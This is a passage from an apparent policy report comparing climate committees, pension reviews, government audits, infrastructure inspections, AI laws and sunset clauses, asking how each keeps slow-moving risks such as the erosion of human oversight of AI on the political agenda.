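The tone did change. In a related paper, Averchenkova, Machani and Pabreja (2026) analysed debates on net zero between March 2023 and March 2025, when the parties had begun to disagree sharply about climate policy. Politicians on all sides still cited the committee and mostly treated it as an authority. But government members used its analysis mainly to defend investment in fossil fuels and the reversal of earlier policies, while opposition members used it to point out gaps. The researchers conclude that governments can and do interpret the committee's findings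 selectively, or misrepresent them, because its advice is not binding. The earlier study had found little sign of this. A commission can evidently stay in the debate for seventeen years while losing some control over how politicians use its work.

### Which recommendations governments accept

Being quoted is evidence of an effect on the agenda. The best evidence of what governments did comes from a University of East Anglia study, *The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies* (Dudley, Holmes and colleagues, 2026), which matched the committee's recommendations from 2009 to 2020 with the government's written replies. The committee made 700 recommendations in its progress reports over those years, and the researchers classified the replies to 592 of them as accepting, rejecting or non-committal.

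The government accepted 23%. Of those, it accepted only 2% in full, which works out at about three recommendations in twelve years. CAST's *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), a briefing on the same research, separates advice on cutting emissions from advice on adapting to a warmer climate:

| Type of advice | Replies studied | Rejected | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|
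| Cutting emissions | 484 | 47% | 31% |
| Adapting to climate change | 108 | 49% | 24% |

Governments have now accepted the recommended level for all seven carbon budgets, though they have not always followed the advice exactly. Parliament asked for an extra review of the budget for 2023 to 2027, and in 2016 it declined to count emissions from international shipping. A carbon budget binds whoever is in office twelve years later, whereas a recommendation on home insulation costs money and annoys people immediately. CAST reports that advice about buildings was among the least likely to succeed.

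Advice on emissions was over four times more likely to be accepted if it cut across several sectors than if it addressed only one. For advice on adaptation, only repetition predicted acceptance, and repeated recommendations were nearly five times as likely to be accepted as new ones. This is encouraging for standing commissions, which can repeat their advice, unlike one-off inquiries.

The government accepted advice on emissions less often when it contained a number or a deadline. CAST recommends that advisory bodies give short, clear and direct advice, partly so that others can hold the government to its answer, but a commission could also raise its acceptance rate by being vague. The acceptance rate is therefore a poor target for such a body, even if it is useful for outsiders to measure.

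### What the figures can't show about cause

A government that accepts a recommendation may have been planning to do it anyway. On adaptation, ministers were less likely to reject advice that fitted their existing policies, which is what we would expect if some acceptances simply described what was already under way. The unbroken run of carbon budgets may also overstate the committee's influence, because the committee knows roughly what Parliament will pass and may not recommend much more. Repeated proposals may succeed because repetition wears ministers down, but also because the committee repeats the ones it thinks have a chance, or because circumstances change in the meantime.

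Written replies can also understate impact, since a minister may reject a proposal and adopt something close to it two years later. Dudley and colleagues used written acceptance as a stand-in for impact and left for further research how much of the accepted advice governments carried out. The features they measured left much of the variation in replies unexplained.

Emissions are no better as a test. Britain met its first two carbon budgets only because the financial crisis slowed the economy and accounting rules changed. We also can't compare Britain with an otherwise identical country that has no committee, because countries that create such bodies tend to be already inclined to act.

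Britain had a standing Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution from 1970 to 2011. According to a history cited by Dudley and colleagues, governments were more likely to follow its advice when public support for action was at a peak. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows and suggests that the commission kept proposals ready until people wanted them, but did not make up for the lack of public interest between those peaks.

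The evidence for an effect on the agenda is stronger, though not conclusive either. Mentions in Parliament could have followed the news, and MPs who wanted tougher policy might have found another authority to quote. But mentions grew during the first decade, while politicians were occupied with a banking crisis and then Brexit, and the Act itself created several of the occasions for debate. I doubt Parliament would have voted on 2042 emissions without a law requiring it.

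### Denmark's stronger law

On paper, the Danish climate council is more powerful than the British one. The Danish Climate Act of 2020 adds what Averchenkova calls a duty to act. If Denmark is not likely to meet its climate targets, the minister must present new measures, and Parliament can demand more. Møllgaard (2022), who chairs the council, describes the annual cycle in *Danish Climate Change governance framework*. The council reviews the government's policy in February, the government publishes its climate programme in September, the council comments on it in October or November, and Parliament debates whether the duty applies in December.

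In February 2026 the council concluded that the path to the 2030 target, a 70% cut in emissions, was not clear, though it had been satisfied a year earlier. The government's figures showed Denmark beating the target by 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the council expected delays in farming and carbon capture to cause shortfalls larger than that, according to doi.dk's *Climate Council* (2026). The council's chair asked for a plan B. The climate minister, Lars Aagaard, agreed that the work was unfinished but declined to publish one because it might unsettle companies.

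He could do this because the duty depends on the minister's own assessment as well as the council's. In May the ministry lowered its expectations for carbon capture, one of the council's main worries, but still expected to meet the target, by a smaller margin, doi.dk reports. The council may have influenced that revision, or both may have been responding to the same delays. A duty to act is weaker than it sounds if the person who has to act also decides whether the condition for acting has been met.

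Earlier evidence on the Danish council is also discouraging. Dudley and colleagues report that observers thought it had little influence on policy, because Danish parties commit themselves to climate policy through long-term agreements with each other. Although that judgement mostly concerns the years before the 2020 Act, it suggests that a commission matters less where parties already have another way of holding each other to their promises.

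Averchenkova thinks the duty to respond makes a large difference, and gives Germany, which has no such duty, as the case where its absence has limited a council's influence. Her figures leave room for other explanations:

| Country | Staff (approx.) | Does the body advise on targets? | Must the government respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 80 | Yes | Yes, though ministers have proposed weakening this |
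| United Kingdom | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Ireland | 12 | Yes | Indirectly, through a parliamentary committee |
| Sweden | 4 | No, it checks policies against them | No |
| Germany | 3 | No | No |

The German council lacks a right to a reply, but it also has hardly any staff and no say over targets. Governments that take advice seriously probably grant all three, so it is hard to tell which one makes a difference. Greenpeace International commissioned the comparison for a legal case about Swiss climate policy, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on its ranking of designs.

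### A commissioner with a fund and a commission that closed

The Netherlands ties advice on flood risk to funding. A flood killed more than 1,800 people there in 1953, and in 2008 a government committee argued that the country should prepare for rising seas before another flood struck. Under a law in force since 2012, a Delta Commissioner draws up a national programme each year for flood protection and fresh water. Ministers send it to parliament with the budget in September, and a Delta Fund worth more than €1 billion a year pays for the work.

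The Delta Fund addresses a weakness in the British arrangement, where Parliament can adopt a target while the government cuts the spending meant to reach it. A minister who wants the fund's money for something else has to take it openly from flood defences. But the Dutch also have advantages that did not come from their institutions. Much of the country lies below sea level, most voters know it, and engineers broadly agree on what a dyke should withstand. A fund for AI oversight would have no comparable list of works to pay for, at least at first.

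Britain's Pensions Commission was a temporary body. In December 2002 the government appointed three people, led by the businessman Adair Turner, to find out whether Britons were saving enough for old age. They published their analysis of the problem in 2004 but held back their recommendations until late 2005, by which time most of the parties to the pensions debate had accepted the figures. Parliament passed pensions laws in 2007 and 2008. The best-known result is automatic enrolment, under which employers put workers into a pension unless they opt out. It has brought millions of people into saving since 2012.

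The commission's record of changing what was done compares well with the climate committee's 23%. It had one problem to solve, a short list of solutions and a government that wanted a settlement. But it closed in 2006, and people enrolled at the minimum rate were still not saving enough. In July 2025 the government revived the commission to look at this, and its final report is due in 2027. Boin and colleagues' warning about creeping crises applies fairly well here, because partial success had made the remaining problem easier to leave alone. A temporary commission can be very good at reaching a decision, but after it closes somebody else has to notice when that decision is no longer enough.

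### Proposals for an American AI commission

Earlier work has compared climate and AI institutions. *Carbon emissions regulation in the UK* (Diski and Collington, 2024) is one of three case studies that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, commissioned to draw lessons for AI regulation. In the United States, several proposals from 2026 would create some kind of body for AI. They differ mainly in how long it would last and whether anyone would have to obey it.

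Baird proposes a commission that would finish within six months. That suits a subject that moves quickly, and Congress has some experience with temporary commissions. The National Security Commission on AI, which has since closed, delivered its final report in March 2021, and Congress wrote a number of its recommendations into defence legislation. Six months is enough time to settle what a law should contain, but not to observe a change such as code review getting less careful over two years.

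The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, prefers a joint select committee, with members from both the House and the Senate. Its advantage is that the people who learn about the subject also vote on it. Many committees now have a claim to part of AI, and a joint committee could look at the whole. But its members would also face election, and legislators' attention tends to drift. A joint select committee on the federal deficit, set up in 2011, ended within months without an agreement.

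Sunstein's regulatory commission would go furthest, because it is the only proposal that could set binding rules for companies without Congress having to act each time. American regulatory commissions, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, usually have several members with overlapping terms, so no single election replaces them all. The commission would also be the hardest proposal to pass, and its independence would depend partly on how freely a president can dismiss its members, a question that has divided American courts and presidents for a century.

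The fourth idea is to rebuild a technology office inside Congress, like the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised legislators until they closed it in 1995. As a standing body, it could return to the same questions year after year. It would have no power over companies or the executive branch. The old office also had no right to a response to its advice, but Congress could easily give a new one that right. Federal agencies already have to tell Congress what they have done about recommendations from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, and the same rule could cover the new office's advice on AI.

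The last two are better suited to slow-moving risks than the first two because they would still exist in five years. It might be sensible to have a short commission draft the law and a permanent office monitor what happens afterwards. The Pensions Commission shows how much a short commission can achieve and how easily the permanent office gets left out.

### Two AI bodies that already exist

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and produce an annual summary of the evidence. Under the resolution, their findings should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and governments have no duty to respond. The yearly report gives AI a regular place in the diplomatic calendar, but the British count of mentions suggests that its reach may be limited. MPs cited their own committee far more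 than the IPCC, although the IPCC is the more eminent scientific body. Much of the difference probably comes from the committee's focus on British policy, which an international panel cannot match.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models, including for dangerous abilities. Its predecessor started in 2023 with £100 million, while the climate committee now runs on £6 million to £7 million a year. But unlike the committee, the institute was not created by an act of Parliament. Ministers set it up inside a government department, and it has relied on voluntary agreements with companies for access to their models. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" and narrowed its focus, announcing that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change may have been sensible, but it needed no vote, and a later minister could also drop the erosion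 of oversight from the institute's work without one.

The two AI bodies have expertise, and one has plenty of money, but neither has the features that gave the climate committee its place in the timetable. A law could require the British institute to report to Parliament each year and ministers to reply, without giving the institute any power over companies. That would probably help keep AI risks on the agenda. It would do less to influence decisions, because the institute would have no target to measure policy against. The climate committee has one, and a judge could strike down the government's climate plans because the Act states that target as a number. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for human oversight of AI. Until somebody does, an AI commission could report that oversight was getting worse but would struggle to show that the government had broken a promise.

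### Technocracy, capture and delay

Critics of expert commissions worry that unelected people end up making political choices. When Britain designed its climate law, David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, wanted an independent body that could adjust the targets itself, but the Labour government kept that decision for ministers, according to Carbon Brief. Representatives of the committee the law created told MPs, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that some climate policy decisions are political and that their job is to supply sound evidence for them.

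Ministers have rejected expert advice, which suggests that they do make the decisions. This is less convincing for carbon budgets, where governments have adopted the experts' figure every time, once without a full debate. Evidence and politics would be harder to separate in AI, because how much human control is worth giving up for faster or cheaper work is a question of values from the start. A commission could publish the options and their likely consequences and leave the choice to legislators, ideally with a mandatory debate.

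Another worry is that industry will capture the body. Averchenkova reports that Ireland's climate council has reserved seats for people who hold certain other posts, including a representative of farming, and that critics told researchers these seats made it harder for the council to recommend deep cuts in farm emissions. She recommends filling seats by open competition, choosing members for their expertise, protecting the budget and banning money from the industry concerned.

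These rules would help with AI but would not be enough. A few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge and pay far more than a public body can, and many independent experts have worked for them or hope to. A body that depends on those companies for access also has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Excluding everyone with ties to industry would leave it short of people who understand the systems. It would probably be better to let such people give evidence and work on the staff under published conflict-of-interest rules, reserve a majority of seats for people without such ties, and give the body a legal right to information so that it does not depend on the companies' goodwill.

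The remaining objection is that governments have sometimes appointed commissions to avoid deciding. Even with the successful Pensions Commission, almost ten years passed between its appointment and the first worker being automatically enrolled. A delay that long in AI could outlast the problem. Most of those years came after the commission had reported, though, while the government passed legislation and employers prepared. An inquiry does most damage when ministers can say that nothing should happen until it finishes. A law can prevent this by setting a deadline for the body's first report, requiring a reply within a few months, and stating that existing regulators should carry on in the meantime. Standing commissions are harder to use as an excuse because they never finish, and a minister who wants to wait for the next annual report has to explain what was wrong with the last one.

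## Do mandated periodic reviews lead to action?

Legislatures very often order an existing agency to report on a problem at fixed intervals instead of creating a commission, because this requires almost nothing of them. Whether the reports lead to action depends largely on what the law requires after publication. Some reviews only inform whoever chooses to read them. Others require a response, such as the one British ministers must give the Climate Change Committee every year. Inspections of bridges, dams and reactors have stronger consequences, because a bad result can close the structure or force its owner to pay for repairs.

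### The Social Security deadline

Social Security, the American public pension system, pays benefits mainly from a tax on wages and keeps past surpluses in trust funds. The law requires a board of trustees to report to Congress every year on whether the money will last, and the trustees look 75 years ahead. According to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026), the retirement fund will run out in the last quarter of 2032. Income would then cover 78% of promised benefits. If Congress merged the retirement fund with the healthier disability fund, the money would last until the third quarter of 2034, and income would then cover 83% of benefits.

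The 2026 Social Security trustees' report was the 86th, by the count in the National Committee to Preserve Social Security and Medicare's *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026). Congress doesn't have to respond to these reports, and it last passed a major reform in 1983. By late 1982 the retirement fund was borrowing from other trust funds, and without a new law it could not have paid full benefits on time from July 1983. The reform, which President Reagan signed that April, brought forward tax increases, made some benefits taxable for the first time, and scheduled a rise in the retirement age from 65 to 67, starting about twenty years later.

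The trustees had been warning of a shortfall for years before Congress acted, so the deadline seems to have prompted the action, not the warnings. The trustees' figures probably did help once Congress had to act, because the two parties could bargain from a shared estimate of the shortfall.

For more than thirty years the trustees have again projected that the money would run out, and Congress has passed nothing on the scale of 1983. The projected date has moved in both directions (it was around 2030 in the late 1990s and around 2040 a few years later), which gave politicians some excuse for waiting. That excuse is weaker now that the gap over the next 75 years equals 4.42% of taxable wages. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) describes the gap as the largest in nearly half a century and 2.3 times the 2010 projection.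 Lower assumptions about births and immigration explain much of the recent increase. Congress also widened the gap in July 2025 with a tax law that reduces what the funds collect from taxing benefits.

When the disability fund nearly ran out in earlier years, Congress acted by letting it borrow or by diverting payroll taxes from the retirement fund. This kept payments going but did not change the overall shortfall.

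The Social Security trustees' annual report has repeatedly publicized the projected date of benefit cuts, but it has not led to action until shortly before that date. The trustees point out that acting sooner would leave more options and give the public more time to prepare. Even so, Social Security has an advantage over most slow-moving AI risks, because actuaries can estimate when benefits will fall by law. The erosion of oversight has no comparable date. An annual report on it would have to describe a gradual decline, and any action would depend on someone finding the latest figure alarming enough.

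The board has also become less independent without much public notice. Two of its six seats are for representatives of the public, and both have been empty since July 2015. The four people who signed the 2026 report all hold government posts.

### Reports that arrive late or go unread

Unlike the trustees' report, many required reports are neither published nor covered in the newspapers. Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, used an AI tool to search the statutes of all fifty American states and found about 47,000 reports that the law may require. In California, where the legislature's lawyers keep a database of reports received, the researchers estimate that agencies may never have filed about 30% of those due at regular intervals. Journalists they cite found that over 70% of the reports due in the year to February 2024 had not reached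 the lawyers' office by the end of that period. For reports due between January and early December 2024, the share was 84%. Some of these were probably late, and agencies may have sent others elsewhere.

It is harder to measure whether anyone reads the reports that do arrive. In Maryland, agencies and other bodies produced 1,503 reports in a single fiscal year, totaling nearly 42,000 pages. Ho and colleagues calculate that one person would need between 140 and 558 hours to get through them, while the legislature sits for 13 weeks. Legislators divide up their work, but the estimate gives some idea of the competition a new report faces. Some reports do find readers, though download figures from California vary widely. A quarterly report on jet fuel gets about five downloads a year, while the state's IT strategy, which took 3,500 staff hours to write, had over 31,000 in eight months.

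An agency that fails to report may at worst face an uncomfortable hearing, and legislatures rarely check closely enough for that to happen. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), complained in *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) that Congress did not properly record which reports it had received or chase the late ones. More than forty years later, volunteers compared the official list of reports owed to Congress with a public repository meant to hold them. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Evaluating CMRA Compliance* (2026) reports that 266 of the 3,297 listed requirements matched at least one report in the repository.

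That is about 8%, but it doesn't show that agencies ignored the other 92%, because the repository opened only in October 2023, some reports are exempt, and 395 of the reports in it matched nothing on the official list. The comparison is stronger evidence that nobody has a reliable list of required reports than that agencies are failing to submit them. Defense Department officials told the auditors that finding new reporting requirements in legislation and assigning them to an office could take three to six months. GAO's *DOD Should Collect More Stakeholder Input and Performance Data* (2022) found that Congress imposed 1,429 new requirements on the department in 2020, up from 513 in 2000, and that the department did not consistently track whether its reports were on time.

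A legal duty also cannot make an unwilling government produce a report, as the interruption of the US National Climate Assessment showed. Ho and colleagues count 4,638 recurring reports required by federal law. Congress could easily pass a requirement for another on AI, partly because few people would mind if the report never appeared.

### GAO's High-Risk List

At the start of each new Congress, GAO publishes a list of government activities that are especially open to fraud, waste or mismanagement, or that need an overhaul. It began the list in 1990. An area can leave by meeting five criteria, which GAO's *High Risk List* (2025) sets out:

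1. The agency's leaders are strongly committed to fixing the problem.
2. It has the people and resources to do so.
3. It has a plan that identifies the root cause and the solutions.
4. It monitors whether the solutions work and has the results independently validated.
5. It can demonstrate progress.

GAO rates each area as having met, partly met or not met each criterion, so a new agency head and the committee that questions them can see exactly what is missing. Agencies must also reply to Congress about GAO's recommendations within 180 days. Unlike the trustees' report, this system puts a named official under an obligation and describes what would count as finishing.

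The results are mixed but fairly good. GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025) reports that ten areas improved over the previous two years and three got worse. Over the life of its high-risk list, GAO has removed or narrowed about 53% of the areas. But the list has also grown, from 14 areas in 1990 to 38, according to USAFacts' *Which government programs does the Government Accountability Office consider inefficient?* Medicare payments and Pentagon weapons purchases have been on it from the start, and 35 years of regular attention have not produced a lasting solution for either. GAO thinks agencies probably can't fix nearly half of the current areas without legislation.

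Gene Dodaro, then the head of GAO, told senators that work on high-risk areas had brought more than $811 billion in financial benefits over twenty years (Dodaro 2025, *Confronting High Risks and Fiscal Challenges Is Crucial*). GAO calculated this figure itself. The total covers all efforts to deal with the listed problems, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would have come without the list.

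Individual cases give a better sense of whether reviews cause action. The National Institute on Aging dropped a data project on Alzheimer's disease in 2024, saving about $282 million, after GAO found the project's cost estimate weak and Congress urged a pause. But GAO acknowledges that other developments in Alzheimer's research also contributed. GAO's largest recent example, $7.5 billion in savings from a cheaper way to treat radioactive waste, depended on an agreement that was still only proposed.

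The data on cybersecurity come closer to measuring action. GAO has made 4,441 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and by December 2025 agencies had not fully implemented 593 of them. GAO counts the other 87% as implemented or closed. That is far above the 23% acceptance rate for the Climate Change Committee's advice, but the two figures aren't really comparable, because "closed" can include advice that GAO gave up on, and most of GAO's advice asks one agency to manage something better, which puts no noticeable burden on voters. GAO also follows each recommendation until it is resolved, which may explain part of the difference.

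Agencies sometimes miss deadlines even when an auditor tracks them. GAO lets the Defense Department comment on draft reports, and in one review it examined 38 cases in which it had extended the department's deadline for comments. The department missed the new deadline in 13 of them.

Human oversight of AI within federal agencies would fit the High-Risk List quite well. An agency could be asked for a plan and for evidence that its staff still catch the AI's mistakes. Oversight inside private companies would fit less well, because no agency head could fix it.

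### Two reviews of the pension age

In Britain, the Pensions Act 2014 requires the government to review the state pension age every six years. *Independent Report on State Pension age*, Morrissey's call for evidence for the current review, explains that the minister must appoint someone to write an independent report. The Government Actuary's Department supplies a second report, on life expectancy. The minister must then reach a conclusion and publish it.

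The law already provided for the pension age to reach 68 between 2044 and 2046. In the first review, in 2017, the businessman John Cridland recommended making the change seven years earlier, between 2037 and 2039. The government agreed but put off legislating until after the next review. In that review, in 2023, the Conservative peer Lucy Neville-Rolfe recommended 2041 to 2043, and ministers postponed the decision until after a general election. Neither review has changed the dates in the law, and the present government started a third in July 2025.

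No government had enacted the 2017 promise by July 2026, but it was still shaping forecasts of the public finances. That month the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, described the 2037 to 2039 timetable as government policy. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether that was right, the minister replied that the previous government had made the commitment and that this one would first consider the matter in the current review (UK Parliament, *State Retirement Pensions*, 2026).

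Postponement may have been justified, because life expectancy had been rising more slowly than forecasters had expected when Parliament set the timetable, and this weakened the case for an earlier increase. A review can be useful even if it leads to no change. Accepting a recommendation and then leaving it for a later government is harder to defend.

The reviews did put the pension age on the agenda twice when many ministers would have preferred to avoid it. But a review at a fixed interval can also come too late for a decision. Which?'s *Take charge of your retirement planning* explains that the government must give people at least ten years' notice of a change, so it would have to confirm a 2037 increase by 2027. The review's legal deadline is March 2029, so ministers could meet it and still miss the 2027 date. A similar problem could arise with AI if a company's practices became hard to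 reverse before a review of them was due.

### When failing an inspection has consequences

In December 1967 the Silver Bridge, between West Virginia and Ohio, collapsed during the evening rush hour and killed 46 people. Congress ordered national inspection standards the following year. Since the early 1970s, states have had to inspect most road bridges every two years. Inspectors score the main parts of the bridge, and engineers work out how much weight it can safely carry. If the bridge can't carry normal traffic, the owner has to post a weight limit, or close it if it can't carry three tons.

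An inspector's finding can therefore lead to action the same day. In May 2021 an inspector on the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis found a steel beam cracked almost all the way through. Although the bridge is one of the main crossings of the Mississippi, the authorities closed it within hours, without needing a legislator to take an interest first. It stayed closed to traffic for nearly three months.

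The share of American bridges in the worst condition category fell from about 20% in the early 1990s to about 7% in recent years. Inspections can explain only part of this decline, because Congress also funded repairs. But for many years a bridge's eligibility for federal repair funds depended partly on its inspection scores, so a bad score helped secure some of the money to fix it.

British reservoirs have an even better record. Two dam failures in 1925, at Dolgarrog in Wales and Skelmorlie in Scotland, killed 21 people, and Parliament responded with a safety law in 1930 and a stronger one in 1975. At least once every ten years, an independent engineer must inspect every large reservoir in England that could endanger life. The owner pays the engineer but must choose one from a government-approved panel. The owner must also carry out any work the engineer says is needed for safety. If the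 owner doesn't, the regulator can have the work done and bill the owner.

Nobody in Britain has died in a dam failure since 1925. Better engineering must explain some of this, and so must the age of the dams, since many failures happen when a reservoir first fills. Still, it is hard to think of a better safety record among the methods governments have used to keep attention on a slow risk. The record has lasted through long periods when hardly any politician was thinking about reservoirs.

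Nuclear operators in Britain, France and many other countries must carry out a full safety review of each plant every ten years. They compare the plant with current standards as well as with its original design, and the regulator can require improvements as a condition of keeping it open. In late 2021, checks during a ten-yearly shutdown at Civaux in western France found cracks in pipes connected to the cooling system. The operator, EDF, then took other reactors out of service to look for the same problem, and about a dozen were shut by the spring. The safety procedure took precedence even though Europe was short of gas because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made closing reactors especially difficult politically. French nuclear output in 2022 fell to its lowest level in more than thirty years.

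### What inspectors missed

Inspections have also failed, often because inspectors were looking for wear when the fault was in the design. Inspectors visited the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis every year, but it collapsed in August 2007, killing 13 people. The steel plates joining its beams had been about half as thick as they should have been since it opened in the 1960s. Inspectors looked for rust and cracks, and routine calculations of how much weight the bridge could carry did not include the plates.

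Mandated periodic reviews can fail to prevent disasters. The Toddbrook reservoir in Derbyshire had its ten-yearly inspection in November 2018. Nine months later its spillway broke up in heavy rain, and about 1,500 people had to leave the town below. An independent review attributed the failure to the spillway's poor design, made worse by patchy maintenance. Japanese nuclear operators were also reviewing their plants every ten years before the Fukushima accident in 2011. The International Atomic Energy Agency later criticised those reviews for falling short of international practice, including in how they reassessed natural hazards. The inspections that Congress introduced in response to the Silver Bridge collapse might well have missed its cause, a small crack hidden inside a joint. Investigators concluded that no inspector could have seen the crack without taking the joint apart.

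Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge failed for a different reason. Inspectors had rated it poor for about a decade and repeatedly told the city to clear the drains and repair the corroded legs, but the city didn't do it. In January 2022 the bridge fell into a ravine with a bus on it, injuring several people but killing no one. Investigators also found errors in the calculations of how much weight the bridge could carry, and correct calculations might have led to its closure. The inspections were formally supposed to have consequences, but in practice the city could ignore the reports.

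For AI, the design failures may be the more important warning. An inspector who checks whether a company follows its safety procedures will find where staff have stopped following them, but could easily miss a procedure that was never adequate, such as one that requires a person to approve every AI decision but allows only four seconds for each.

### Reviews already written into AI law

Existing rules on AI contain quite a few periodic reviews, most of them of the weaker kinds.

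| Review | Who has to do something | What follows if nobody acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 112 | The European Commission must review and report | The rules stay as they are |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers must publish a safety framework and review it yearly | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation by a developer |
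| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation by a developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large AI developers must have a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Not yet tested |

The International AI Safety Report summarises evidence and, by design, does not recommend policies. Governments agreed to commission it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. No law requires anyone to read the report or respond to it, and governments could stop supporting it without repealing anything. It does cover risks to human autonomy, including people's tendency to trust AI output too readily, so at least one regular international document addresses the erosion of oversight. Perhaps the report would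 be most useful in the way the trustees' figures were in 1983, as a set of facts that governments already accept when something forces them to negotiate.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to change the lists of banned AI practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must consider whether the high-risk list needs new areas and whether supervision is working. It must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission sends its reports to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the member states, but neither has to reply.

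Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must propose amendments after a review only if it thinks they are necessary. But it can change parts of the high-risk list itself unless Parliament or the Council objects, so it can act on some of its own findings. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. The 2029 evaluation would be a natural occasion to ask whether people do oversee them in practice, though Article 112 doesn't specifically require this.

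The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and publish any important change within 30 days, with their reasons. A company that loosens its safety commitments one clause at a time therefore leaves a public record of each change, but nobody has to read that record or object to it. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework, but weakening the framework first and then following it is usually legal.

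SB 53 also requires a state department to advise the legislature every year, starting in 2027, on whether the law's definitions of the models and companies it covers are out of date. This is sensible in a field that changes so quickly, but the legislature has no duty to respond, and California's record with recurring reports suggests that the department may not submit its reports at all.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will publish an annual report. A company that neglects its duties risks a fine, but the public and the legislature can ignore what it publishes. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the revenue threshold covers. The fine may still hurt the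 company's reputation, but it is a much weaker measure than closing a bridge.

The Illinois audits come closest to an inspection, since someone outside the company has to look. How much they achieve will depend on what the auditors check and whether a bad result obliges the company to change anything. If they check only whether the company kept its own promises, they will miss promises that were too weak. Reservoir inspection suggests that audits can still work when companies choose and pay their own auditors, provided that the state approves who can do the work and makes the auditors' safety recommendations binding. Auditors would also need something to measure. For instance, they could insert known errors into AI-written code and count how many the company's reviewers catch, which would reveal more about human oversight than a signed statement that a person had approved every change.

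## Do sunset clauses force a real second look?

A law with a sunset clause ends unless the legislature renews it, whereas a legislature can ignore a review and leave the law unchanged. Normally, people who want to change a law need a majority in each chamber, while its defenders only have to block them at one stage. As an expiry date approaches, the defenders need the majority, and a single committee chair may be able to stop them.

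The American legal scholar Jacob Gersen set out the theory in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). He defines temporary legislation as statutes with a clause that ends their legal authority on a specified date, and notes that they make up a significant part of Congress's work. A permanent law takes a lot of effort to pass but little to keep. A temporary one may be easier to pass, because its opponents concede less, but its supporters have to make the effort again at each renewal. Temporary laws also let legislators learn from the first few years before they commit themselves. Gersen finds this most attractive for newly recognised risks, where legislators know little and may be acting in a panic.

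The deadline should also draw attention, since it creates one of Kingdon's scheduled policy windows. But Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting legislation* that sunset provisions don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, and that they harm the political process. Congress has also written some sunset provisions without intending a second look. It made the 2001 tax cuts expire after 2010 largely to comply with Senate budget rules.

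*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) models the renewal vote and concludes that renewal depends on whether the legislators whose votes are needed can accept the permanent law that would apply after a lapse, rather than on the temporary policy itself. Legislators who find the permanent law acceptable can let a successful temporary law expire or demand major concessions for saving it, while those who don't will renew even a poor one. This is a model, but it explains a good deal of what has happened in practice.

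### Texas adds a staffed review

Texas probably has the best-developed system. Since 1977 most state agencies there have had an expiry date, usually twelve years away. Before that date, the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission, whose members are mostly legislators, examine the agency and publish a report. The commission holds hearings and makes recommendations, which go into a bill to continue the agency. If the bill fails, the agency closes, though it may keep operating for up to a year first, according to the commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2021).

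The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas legislators abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and transferred or merged another 54. They have adopted about 80% of the commission's recommendations, while British ministers accepted 23% of those from the Climate Change Committee. The Texas rate is higher partly because several of the people who make the recommendations also vote on them. But the expiry date must help too, since legislators have to pass a bill about the agency anyway and the recommendations are already in it.

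The debate in Texas is therefore often substantial, though it tends to be about how an agency should work and seldom about whether it should exist. It can also turn into a fight about an unrelated issue. *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017) describes several agencies, including the board that licenses doctors, waiting that summer for the legislation they needed to continue. Hardly anyone wanted to close the board, but the lieutenant governor had held up the bill to force a special session on other matters, including which toilets transgender people could use. The legislature then gave the agencies two more years.

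Because these bills have to pass, legislators also add other provisions to them. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use the bills to make government bigger.

More than half of American states had passed sunset laws by the early 1980s, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission, and about a dozen later repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of staff time and closed few agencies. Those states may have been judging their laws by the wrong result, since Texas also closes few agencies, and most of the changes its reviews produce are to agencies it keeps.

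### Surveillance and counter-terrorism powers

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, which also collects messages from Americans who write to them. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The Senate took up the first renewal in the last days of December and rejected every amendment. The debate was serious by 2024, when the House split 212 to 212 on requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages. The tie defeated the amendment, but the final law tightened the rules for FBI searches and extended the programme by only two years.

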